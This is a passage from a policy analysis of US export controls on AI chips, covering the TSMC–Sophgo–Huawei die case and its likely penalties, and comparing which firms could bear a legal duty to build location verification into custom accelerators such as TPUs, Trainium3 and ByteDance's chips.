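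Sophgo, the company that ordered the chips, had a real business, and an order for an AI chip from it would not have seemed strange. According to PhoneArena, Chinese universities and police stations had bought AI chips from Sophgo and Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining equipment. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies. TSMC's mistake was therefore harder to avoid than it sounds when Warren calls the company an "intermediary shell entity" or the House Select Committee on China calls it Huawei's "front company".

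There were warning signs, though. In 2021, Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting semiconductor engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and were fined, the Taipei Times reported. This was a good reason for TSMC to ask more questions about a customer related to Bitmain, although none of it pointed to Huawei.

None of these accounts mentions a design-service company such as Alchip. The reports and letters describe Sophgo, or the intermediary, as ordering directly from TSMC. Sophgo or Huawei may still have hired outside engineers for the layout, but there is no public evidence that either did. Such engineers would not need to have any part in the order.

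### Listings, lost orders and an open investigation

The first companies affected included some that nobody had accused of helping Huawei. In November 2024, on US orders, TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips from the 13th, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*.

In January 2025, Commerce added 25 companies based in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo and companies linked to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. Sophgo therefore needs a licence to obtain goods covered by the EAR, and Commerce generally refuses to grant one. This is a severe punishment for a company that designs chips but has no factory.

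BIS wrote the foundry rule in the same month, but some lawmakers doubted that it worked. Reuters' Alexandra Alper reported in August 2026 that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, had urged Commerce to enforce the rule. The committee worried that foundries could still send bare dies to designers outside China that BIS had not approved. By the committee's account, TSMC had also supplied bare dies in the Sophgo affair. Someone else then packaged them, so TSMC may never have seen the finished processor.

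As far as the public record shows, the investigation of TSMC is still open. In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. If $1 billion was the maximum, TSMC's sales of the die would have come to about $500 million, or roughly $170 for each of 3 million dies. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) said it was unclear how and when the investigation would end.

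Neither Commerce nor TSMC appears to have announced a penalty by late November 2026. The House committee's letter of December 2025 praises Commerce for "holding TSMC accountable", but its footnote leads back to the report of a possible fine, not to a settlement. Warren's letter of July 2026 cites the same report and mentions no penalty against TSMC. TSMC writes in its annual report that it has been cooperating with requests for documents since October 2024. It lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding, though an investigation that has not reached a court might not count as one.

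Two other settlements give a rough idea of what TSMC might pay. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for unlicensed shipments through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, puts the value of the shipments at about $126 million, so the penalty was twice their value, the legal maximum. The German company Bosch sold about $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence and agreed to pay $36 million, half their value, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).

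Bosch had reported itself and cooperated. TSMC also notified the authorities, so it can argue for similar treatment, though an outside laboratory had apparently found the die first. At Bosch's rate, sales of $500 million would mean a penalty of about $250 million. TSMC can also argue that Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders. Bosch and Applied Materials could not make this argument, because their buyers were the restricted companies or their affiliates.

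That argument may reduce a fine but not eliminate it. TSMC warns shareholders that export controls can depend on chip features that a foundry may be unable to verify, and that it could still be in violation if an export lacked the necessary licence. TechSpot describes TSMC's supply to Huawei as apparently inadvertent. Sophgo was much better placed to know where the dies were going. Commerce has added Sophgo to its list, which already included Huawei, while TSMC has lost a customer and spent two years under investigation.

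### Where liability and commercial loss fell

The US government acted against the Chinese buyer first in both cases, partly because that was easier. Commerce can list a foreign company by publishing a notice, but to penalize a supplier, it must establish which shipments broke which rule and then settle or argue the case.

The suppliers' legal exposure came from selling and shipping the chips. Alchip would have been at risk if it had kept delivering processors after the listing because it was the seller, and its part in the design would hardly have mattered. Neither case tests the legal position of a partner that does the layout but never buys the chips, as Alchip does for Amazon's own set of Trainium3 masks.

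The Sophgo case would have been much more complicated if a turnkey partner had been involved. TSMC would have sold the dies to a design house, perhaps a Taiwanese one, which would have resold them to Sophgo. The design house would have known more about the end customer than TSMC did, and Commerce could have investigated both. Phytium's signed promise about military use suggests that such a company might defend itself by citing its customer's assurances, and that this defence could be weak.

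Commercial losses bore little relation to blame. Alchip expected to lose up to a quarter of its annual revenue over a customer it could legally supply until that week, while a $1 billion fine would be less than 1% of TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122 billion. Other chip designers were also affected. When the November 2026 rule tightened the checks that followed the Sophgo affair, TSMC reportedly held back shipments even to some non-Chinese designers, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). A small design partner may therefore be very cautious under a new mandate, whether or not the law names it.

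Neither case concerned a duty to build something into a chip, and Commerce did not object to any feature missing from Phytium's processors or Sophgo's dies. A location check would have been of limited use in both cases. Phytium was already known to be in China. Sophgo was also a Chinese customer, so a die that reported a location in China would not have revealed that Huawei had it.

A designer-based mandate would have had an even more basic problem with the Ascend die because, if Huawei designed it, the company evading the controls would have been responsible for including the governance feature. TSMC could have refused the order had it known of Huawei's involvement, but it could not have added the feature itself.

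Compliance was also simpler for Alchip than it would be under a feature mandate. Alchip only had to find Phytium's name on a public list and stop shipping. To check whether a chip contains a required feature, a seller may need to inspect its RTL, fuses and signed firmware, some of which may belong to another company.

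## Ways to assign the duty, tested on five chip arrangements

The designs, keys and firmware of a custom chip can belong to different companies, so a law that requires a governance feature must specify who has to deliver it. Lawmakers could assign the duty to the owner of the architecture, the seller of record, the company that did the layout, or the exporter or operator. They could also make each company responsible for its own step.

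To compare these options, suppose a law requires every AI accelerator outside the United States to answer a delay check with a signature from a unique key. This is stricter than the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which would accept audits. To comply, someone has to put a root of trust in the chip, write the key, sign the firmware and keep the machine connected.

Location firmware costs little compared with designing the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank paper on the 2025 version of the Act, puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU on a 5-nanometre process at over $500 million. The firmware would cost under $1 million, adding at most 0.2%. New circuits are a bigger problem because they take years. CSIS also expects continuing costs for audits, incident response and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams.

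### The owner of the architecture

Google owns the TPU's architecture, and Amazon owns Trainium's. Each company decides what goes into its chip before its partners start work, and it pays those partners, so it can put a root of trust in the specification and make the layout company and test house cooperate. Both are also large American companies that a US regulator can easily fine.

"Architecture" has no clear legal boundary. OpenAI and Broadcom call Jalapeño "co-developed", and Anthropic reportedly takes part in Trainium's design decisions. Owning the architecture also does not give a company access to everything on the chip, because some circuits are another company's confidential property.

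The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) offers a way around both difficulties. It sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products, most of which apply from 11 December 2027, and places duties on the "manufacturer". A company that has products designed, developed or manufactured by others counts as the manufacturer if it "markets them under its name or trademark". The Act does not require location checks, but a location mandate could use its definition of manufacturer.

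If Amazon sold Trainium3 racks under its own name to a customer in Germany, Amazon would be the manufacturer whether the chips came from its own masks or Alchip's. Alchip would not be, because its name would be on neither set of chips. This is an inference from the Act's definition of a manufacturer, since the Act has no provision specifically about custom AI chips. The result is still better than that of a test based on the purchase order, which would treat the two sets of chips differently.

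The European approach to bought-in parts would also help with confidential designs. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence on components, for example by checking that the supplier has demonstrated conformity, reviewing the component's security update history, or testing it. Amazon would not necessarily have to read the RTL of the Synopsys link circuits, but it would have to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including those circuits.

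A brand is less useful for assigning the duty when one company's chip sits in another company's rack. If Broadcom sold TPU racks in Europe under its own name, it would probably be the manufacturer of the racks. Google might be the manufacturer of the chips inside, but the Act covers components only when someone places them on the market separately.

This option is also weak when the owner is foreign. A US agency can impose a duty on a Chinese company that sets a chip's architecture, but it may have no practical way to enforce it. The European Union partly addresses this by also defining an "importer", a company established in the EU that places a foreign-branded product on the market there. Regulators can then pursue the importer, though it cannot redesign the chip.

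### Chips that stay in their owner's data centre

The European test has a large gap for custom chips. It applies only to products "made available on the market", meaning supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. If Google installs TPUs in its own data centre in the Netherlands and rents out computing time, its customers never receive the chips. Those TPUs are probably outside the Act, though this too is an inference.

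A regulator could still argue that a product is on the market when a private company develops it for its own use. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, state that a product is not on the market if a public body develops it exclusively for its own use, but they contain no such statement about private companies. This argument would stretch the word "supply" a long way, since a company does not ordinarily supply something to itself.

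Turnkey supply makes the question harder. If Broadcom delivered finished TPUs to Google in the Netherlands for payment, that would look like a commercial supply. But Broadcom does not market the TPU under its own name, and Google arguably does not market the chips at all if it keeps them. On a strict reading, the chips would be on the market with no manufacturer. A court would probably find a way to treat Google as the manufacturer, but drafters should not rely on that.

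A separate EU law, Directive 2022/2555, covers operators. It applies to medium-sized and larger cloud companies, and it lets member states set stricter security requirements for the equipment these companies use. A location mandate that copied the European definition of a manufacturer would need a similar rule for operators, because it would otherwise miss the TPUs that Google keeps and the Trainium chips that Amazon runs itself.

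### The seller of record

A seller is easier to identify than a designer because its name is on a contract. The seller also has some power over the buyer. Nvidia got foreign cloud companies to enrol in Fleet Intelligence by making their partner status depend on it, and Broadcom could presumably make a working location check a condition of future contracts with Anthropic.

However, whether a deal has a seller depends on how the lawyers structure it. If Broadcom leases a rack instead of selling it, the law may bind nobody unless "sale" includes leases. Including leases would also make a finance company responsible if it bought racks from Broadcom and leased them out.

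Broadcom could do more than a finance company because it knows the TPU's layout and probably commissions the testing, but it might not hold the firmware keys. Putting the duty on the seller therefore works best where the seller already controls most of the chip, as Nvidia does, and worst for the custom chips that make a special rule necessary.

### The company that did the layout

Every advanced chip needs a layout before a foundry can make it, and only a few outside companies do layout for the hyperscalers. A regulator could supervise Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip and Global Unichip much more easily than all their customers. Assigning the duty to the layout company would also make Alchip responsible for both sets of Trainium3 masks, since it did the layout for each.

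The layout company could check that the chip includes a root of trust. When it starts from RTL or a netlist, it has the chip's logic and could refuse to continue if the root of trust were missing. An open design such as Caliptra would make this check more practical, because engineers could compare the customer's block with the published version. However, they could not confirm from the logic alone that the test house would later write the right key, or that the firmware would use it.

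Such a check is a modest duty. Requiring the layout company to deliver the finished feature would be much less reasonable, because Alchip doesn't decide what Annapurna puts in the RTL and can't sign Amazon's firmware. A package may also contain several dies laid out by different companies. If MediaTek laid out a TPU's input/output die and another company laid out the compute die, each might believe that the root of trust was on the other's die.

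Cost and legal reach count against this option too. A Taiwanese design house with thin margins on turnkey supply would have to insure itself against mistakes in logic it did not write. US regulators have leverage over Alchip but would have less over a design house that worked mainly for Chinese companies and used Chinese tools.

### The exporter or the operator

An exporter already deals with Commerce, which would enforce the mandate and can refuse the exporter's licence. The exporter knows where the chips go first, but an operator knows more about what happens afterwards.

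That knowledge matters because a chip's silence can have several causes. CSIS points out that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no external internet connection, and that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once.

Operators can also show who is using a chip, which a location check cannot. A machine in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. CSIS therefore wants cloud companies to verify their customers, much as banks do. Commerce's November 2026 rule moves in that direction by restricting Chinese AI companies' remote access. John Moolenaar welcomed the change in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

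Exporters and operators cannot add a root of trust to a chip built without one. A hyperscaler that runs its own chips is an exception, because it also sets their architecture. Any other exporter or operator could meet the duty only by buying suitable chips, if they exist. The duty would also require the company under suspicion to report on itself.

### Each company for its own step

The remaining option gives each company the part of the duty that matches its work. The front-end designer would include the root of trust, the layout company would preserve it, the test house would write the key, and the operator would keep the chip reachable. Each company could use what it already knows, and none would have to hand its complete design to another.

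The US Defense Department has long done something similar through its Trusted Supplier programme. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, an agency of the department, accredits companies separately for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing, so a company can qualify for packaging without being able to design a chip. Another category covers companies that combine services from several accredited suppliers, a role similar to that of a turnkey design partner.

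The programme shows that a government can assess each stage of chipmaking separately, but it would be hard to extend to AI accelerators. The department can require accreditation for the chips it buys, but no government buys most TPUs. Accredited companies generally also need US security clearances. This is manageable for a small number of military chips, but most custom AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan.

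Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of computer products, is perhaps a closer technical model. Governments and banks rely on it for the chips in passports and payment cards. A widely used profile divides a smartcard's life into seven phases, from writing its software to everyday use. Evaluators test how well the chip resists attack and inspect its design and manufacturing sites. They can reuse their findings about a site when they evaluate another product designed or made there.

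Smartcard evaluators assume that an attacker may have physical possession of the card, time and laboratory equipment. Governance features need to be evaluated under the same assumption, which Caliptra's threat model does not include. The smartcard method would still need adapting, since AI accelerators are far larger and change more often, and a slow evaluation could take up much of a chip's commercial life.

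When the law divides a duty by step, each company is responsible only for its own work, and the main weakness is that nobody is responsible for whether the parts work together. Common Criteria also avoids this problem, because one company normally applies for the chip's certificate and has to gather the evidence from every site.

A simple calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose five companies each do their step correctly on 98% of chips, and their mistakes are independent. The share of chips on which everything works is

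0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

so about one chip in ten would fail the location check, although every company could show a 98% success rate. The failures could also come from a mismatch rather than a mistake. A test house might write a perfectly good key in a format that the firmware cannot read, with each company having followed its own instructions.

### Passing the duty on by contract

The company the law names can usually pay others to do the work. If the law bound Amazon, Amazon could require Alchip to preserve the root of trust, admit auditors and deliver a record of every certificate written during testing. Alchip would have a strong reason to agree, because Amazon has moved large orders between design partners before. Alchip would then put matching terms in its contract with the test house.

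A contract of this kind transfers the work and some of the cost, but it does not normally change whom the regulator can penalise. The European Union lets a manufacturer appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate, but only to act on its behalf "in relation to specified tasks". The law sets the manufacturer's own duties, so the two companies cannot reassign those duties by agreement alone.

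The customer may also be unable to pass the full cost of a violation to its design partner. Suppose a law imposed a fine of $10,000 for each chip without a working key, and a bad test program affected 50,000 chips. The customer would owe $500 million. If its contract limited the design partner's liability to a $100 million fee, the customer could recover at most $100 million and would bear the other $400 million. A higher limit would help the customer, but a small design house might be unable to pay.

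Timing is a common reason for failure. Broadcom and Google signed their long-term agreement before anyone knew what features the law would require, and Anthropic's leases last for years. Unless those contracts provide for changes in the law, the company that needs help may have to renegotiate from a weak position. Even for a new chip, a start-up might not get the terms it wants from Broadcom or TSMC, which have larger customers waiting.

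Sometimes a chip's user has no contract with the company that signs its firmware. If Anthropic defaulted and a new user took over its TPUs, that user might have an agreement with Broadcom but none with Google, which may hold the firmware keys. Without one, the new user could not require Google to sign an update. A statute could require firmware signers to support a chip after it changes hands, but private contracts alone would not reliably do so.

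Secrecy terms in the licence for a circuit block might also prohibit the customer from showing the block to an auditor. The customer could have an independent laboratory examine it in confidence, as is routine in smartcard certification, but only if the block's owner agreed.

### ByteDance and its design partners

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a useful test because its reported partners include American companies. The evidence comes from anonymously sourced reports that partly conflict. Reuters' *TikTok parent company to develop AI chips with US company* (June 2024) reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on a 5-nanometre custom AI chip, which TSMC would make and which would comply with US export rules.

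Bloomberg's report on the same day was more cautious. Huang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom*, wrote that the companies had discussed such a chip but had not reached a deal. Huang's source added that Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. Existing supply is better evidence of a working relationship than talks are, but this claim comes from one unnamed person.

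It is unconfirmed whether the 5-nanometre project went ahead. TweakTown's *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled* is weak evidence because it relies on a social-media post that cites Korean media. Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026), in *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, mentioned the Broadcom report but did not say what happened to the project. They reported that ByteDance was developing an accelerator called SeedChip and planned at least 100,000 units in 2026. ByteDance called the information inaccurate but did not elaborate.

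In May 2026, *Qualcomm Strikes AI Chip Deal With TikTok Owner ByteDance*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reported that ByteDance would buy millions of custom chips from Qualcomm. It also reported that Qualcomm would turn a design ByteDance had already completed into a chip ready for production. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* describes these as two separate parts of one deal.

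A month later, however, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two companies had not signed a deal. The chips would use some technology from Alphawave Semi, which Qualcomm had bought, and one source described them as video processors. Bloomberg and Reuters may have been writing about different chips, or Bloomberg's sources may have spoken too soon.

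Other reports concern a CPU, not an AI accelerator. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reported that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance speed up development and secure foundry capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* expresses doubt that ByteDance has its own chip design teams. That doubt is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report of a completed in-house design and Reuters' report that ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest in 2022.

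If Bloomberg's account of the Qualcomm deal is right, a duty on the architecture owner would make Qualcomm responsible for the chips it sells from its own designs, and ByteDance responsible for the design it hands over. The two kinds of chip might sit in the same building, but the US government could confidently enforce the duty only for Qualcomm's.

A non-American partner would weaken enforcement further. By October 2026, ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom chips from MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Under that deal, a US duty on the seller or layout company would fall on a Taiwanese company. MediaTek has reasons to obey US rules, including its reliance on TSMC, but Commerce would have less direct power over it than over Qualcomm or Broadcom.

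### The results for five arrangements

The table applies the five options to the hypothetical delay-check law. The Trainium3 row assumes that Amazon uses the chips in Ireland. In the ByteDance row, the partner is an American company that lays out a chip to ByteDance's specification and sells it. The last row assumes that Intel designs an accelerator, makes it in its own factory and sells it to a German customer.

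Every entry is an inference because no existing law assigns this duty. An asterisk marks entries that also depend on press or analyst reports about who does the work.

| Arrangement | Architecture owner | Seller of record | Layout company | Exporter or operator | Each company for its own step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU that Google runs in Malaysia | Google | Broadcom | Broadcom* | Google as operator; Google or Broadcom as exporter | Google, Broadcom* and the test house |
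| TPU racks for Anthropic at a foreign site | Google | Broadcom if it sells; nobody if it leases | Broadcom* | Anthropic or its host as operator; Broadcom or a finance company as exporter | Google, Broadcom*, the test house, Anthropic and the host |
| Trainium3 in Ireland | Amazon | Alchip for its masks; TSMC for Amazon's* | Alchip* | Amazon as operator; Amazon, Alchip or TSMC as exporter | Amazon, Alchip*, Synopsys* and the test house |
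| ByteDance chip with an American partner | ByteDance* | The partner* | The partner* | ByteDance as operator; the partner or TSMC as exporter* | ByteDance, the partner* and the test house |
| Accelerator that Intel designs and makes | Intel | Intel | Intel | The customer as operator; Intel as exporter | Intel, and the customer for operation |

### Where nobody has the duty

The seller option could bind nobody in two cases. Broadcom's lease has no seller unless the law treats a lease as a sale. For Trainium3 chips made with Amazon's own masks, the seller is TSMC, which supplies the chip components. If the law exempted foundries, as the Chip Security Act's drafters intended, the option would bind nobody for these chips, which may be most of the Trainium3 chips.

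Lawmakers could fill that gap by treating a company that orders chips from a foundry as if it had sold them to itself. Amazon would then be responsible for its own masks and Alchip for the others. Every chip would have a responsible company, though Amazon and Alchip could still shift the duty by changing which of them places the order.

The table doesn't show that the ByteDance row applies only if the mandate also covers chips within US performance limits. The reported chips are supposed to stay within those limits, which is why an American company could lawfully help with them. The Chip Security Act mainly covers chips above the limits, so it would usually not cover a chip that ByteDance could lawfully buy.

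Even then, the architecture option would accomplish little. ByteDance might have no assets that a US regulator could easily seize, and it would have little reason to make its own chips traceable. The American partner could refuse to work on a chip without a root of trust, but Beijing might object to a chip that had one. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

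As with Phytium, a location check would be of little use if the chips could lawfully be kept in China. It would be more useful if ByteDance wanted to put them in Malaysia and had promised not to send them to China.

### Where several companies have it

Responsibilities overlap most for the racks built for Anthropic. Suppose 500 TPUs at a foreign site stop responding. Anthropic blames the building's network, the host blames a firmware update, Google says the firmware works elsewhere, and Broadcom says its lease doesn't let its staff into the building. Each may be telling the truth as far as it knows. If the law binds all four companies without ranking their duties, the regulator has to investigate each of them before it learns whether anyone has moved the chips.

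The law could name one company to answer the regulator within a fixed time and require the others to help it. This is close to how Common Criteria treats the company that applies for a certificate. Anthropic would be a reasonable choice for questions about where the racks are, but it could not repair a defect in the root of trust. The law might therefore have to name one company for chip faults and another for missing chips, even though nobody can tell the two apart at first.

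Under joint liability, the regulator could recover the whole fine from any of the companies, which would give them all a reason to cooperate. But this could be harsh on the smallest companies. A test house that earns a few dollars per chip might face a fine based on hardware worth billions. It would either refuse the work or charge for the risk, unless the law limited its liability to mistakes in its own step.

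Overlapping duties cause less trouble when one company can clearly comply. In the Malaysian case, Google sets the architecture, runs the data centre and probably controls the firmware, so a duty on both Google and Broadcom would mostly mean extra paperwork. A duty on Broadcom alone would be worse, because Broadcom would have to ask Google for access to the machines and would be penalised if Google refused.

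The exporter entries also have several possible answers, but for a different reason. The terms of delivery determine whether TSMC, Alchip or Amazon ships a Trainium3 from Taiwan, and lawyers can change those terms without the engineers knowing. Commerce could avoid disputes by requiring the companies to name the responsible exporter before shipment. That would make one company answerable for the paperwork, but it would not give TSMC the ability to add a key.

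The Intel row is simpler because one company designs, lays out, makes and sells the chip. The first three options all bind Intel, which could not claim the foundry exemption. But the German customer controls the power and the network, so even when one company owns the whole design, a location mandate needs a second duty for whoever runs the chip.
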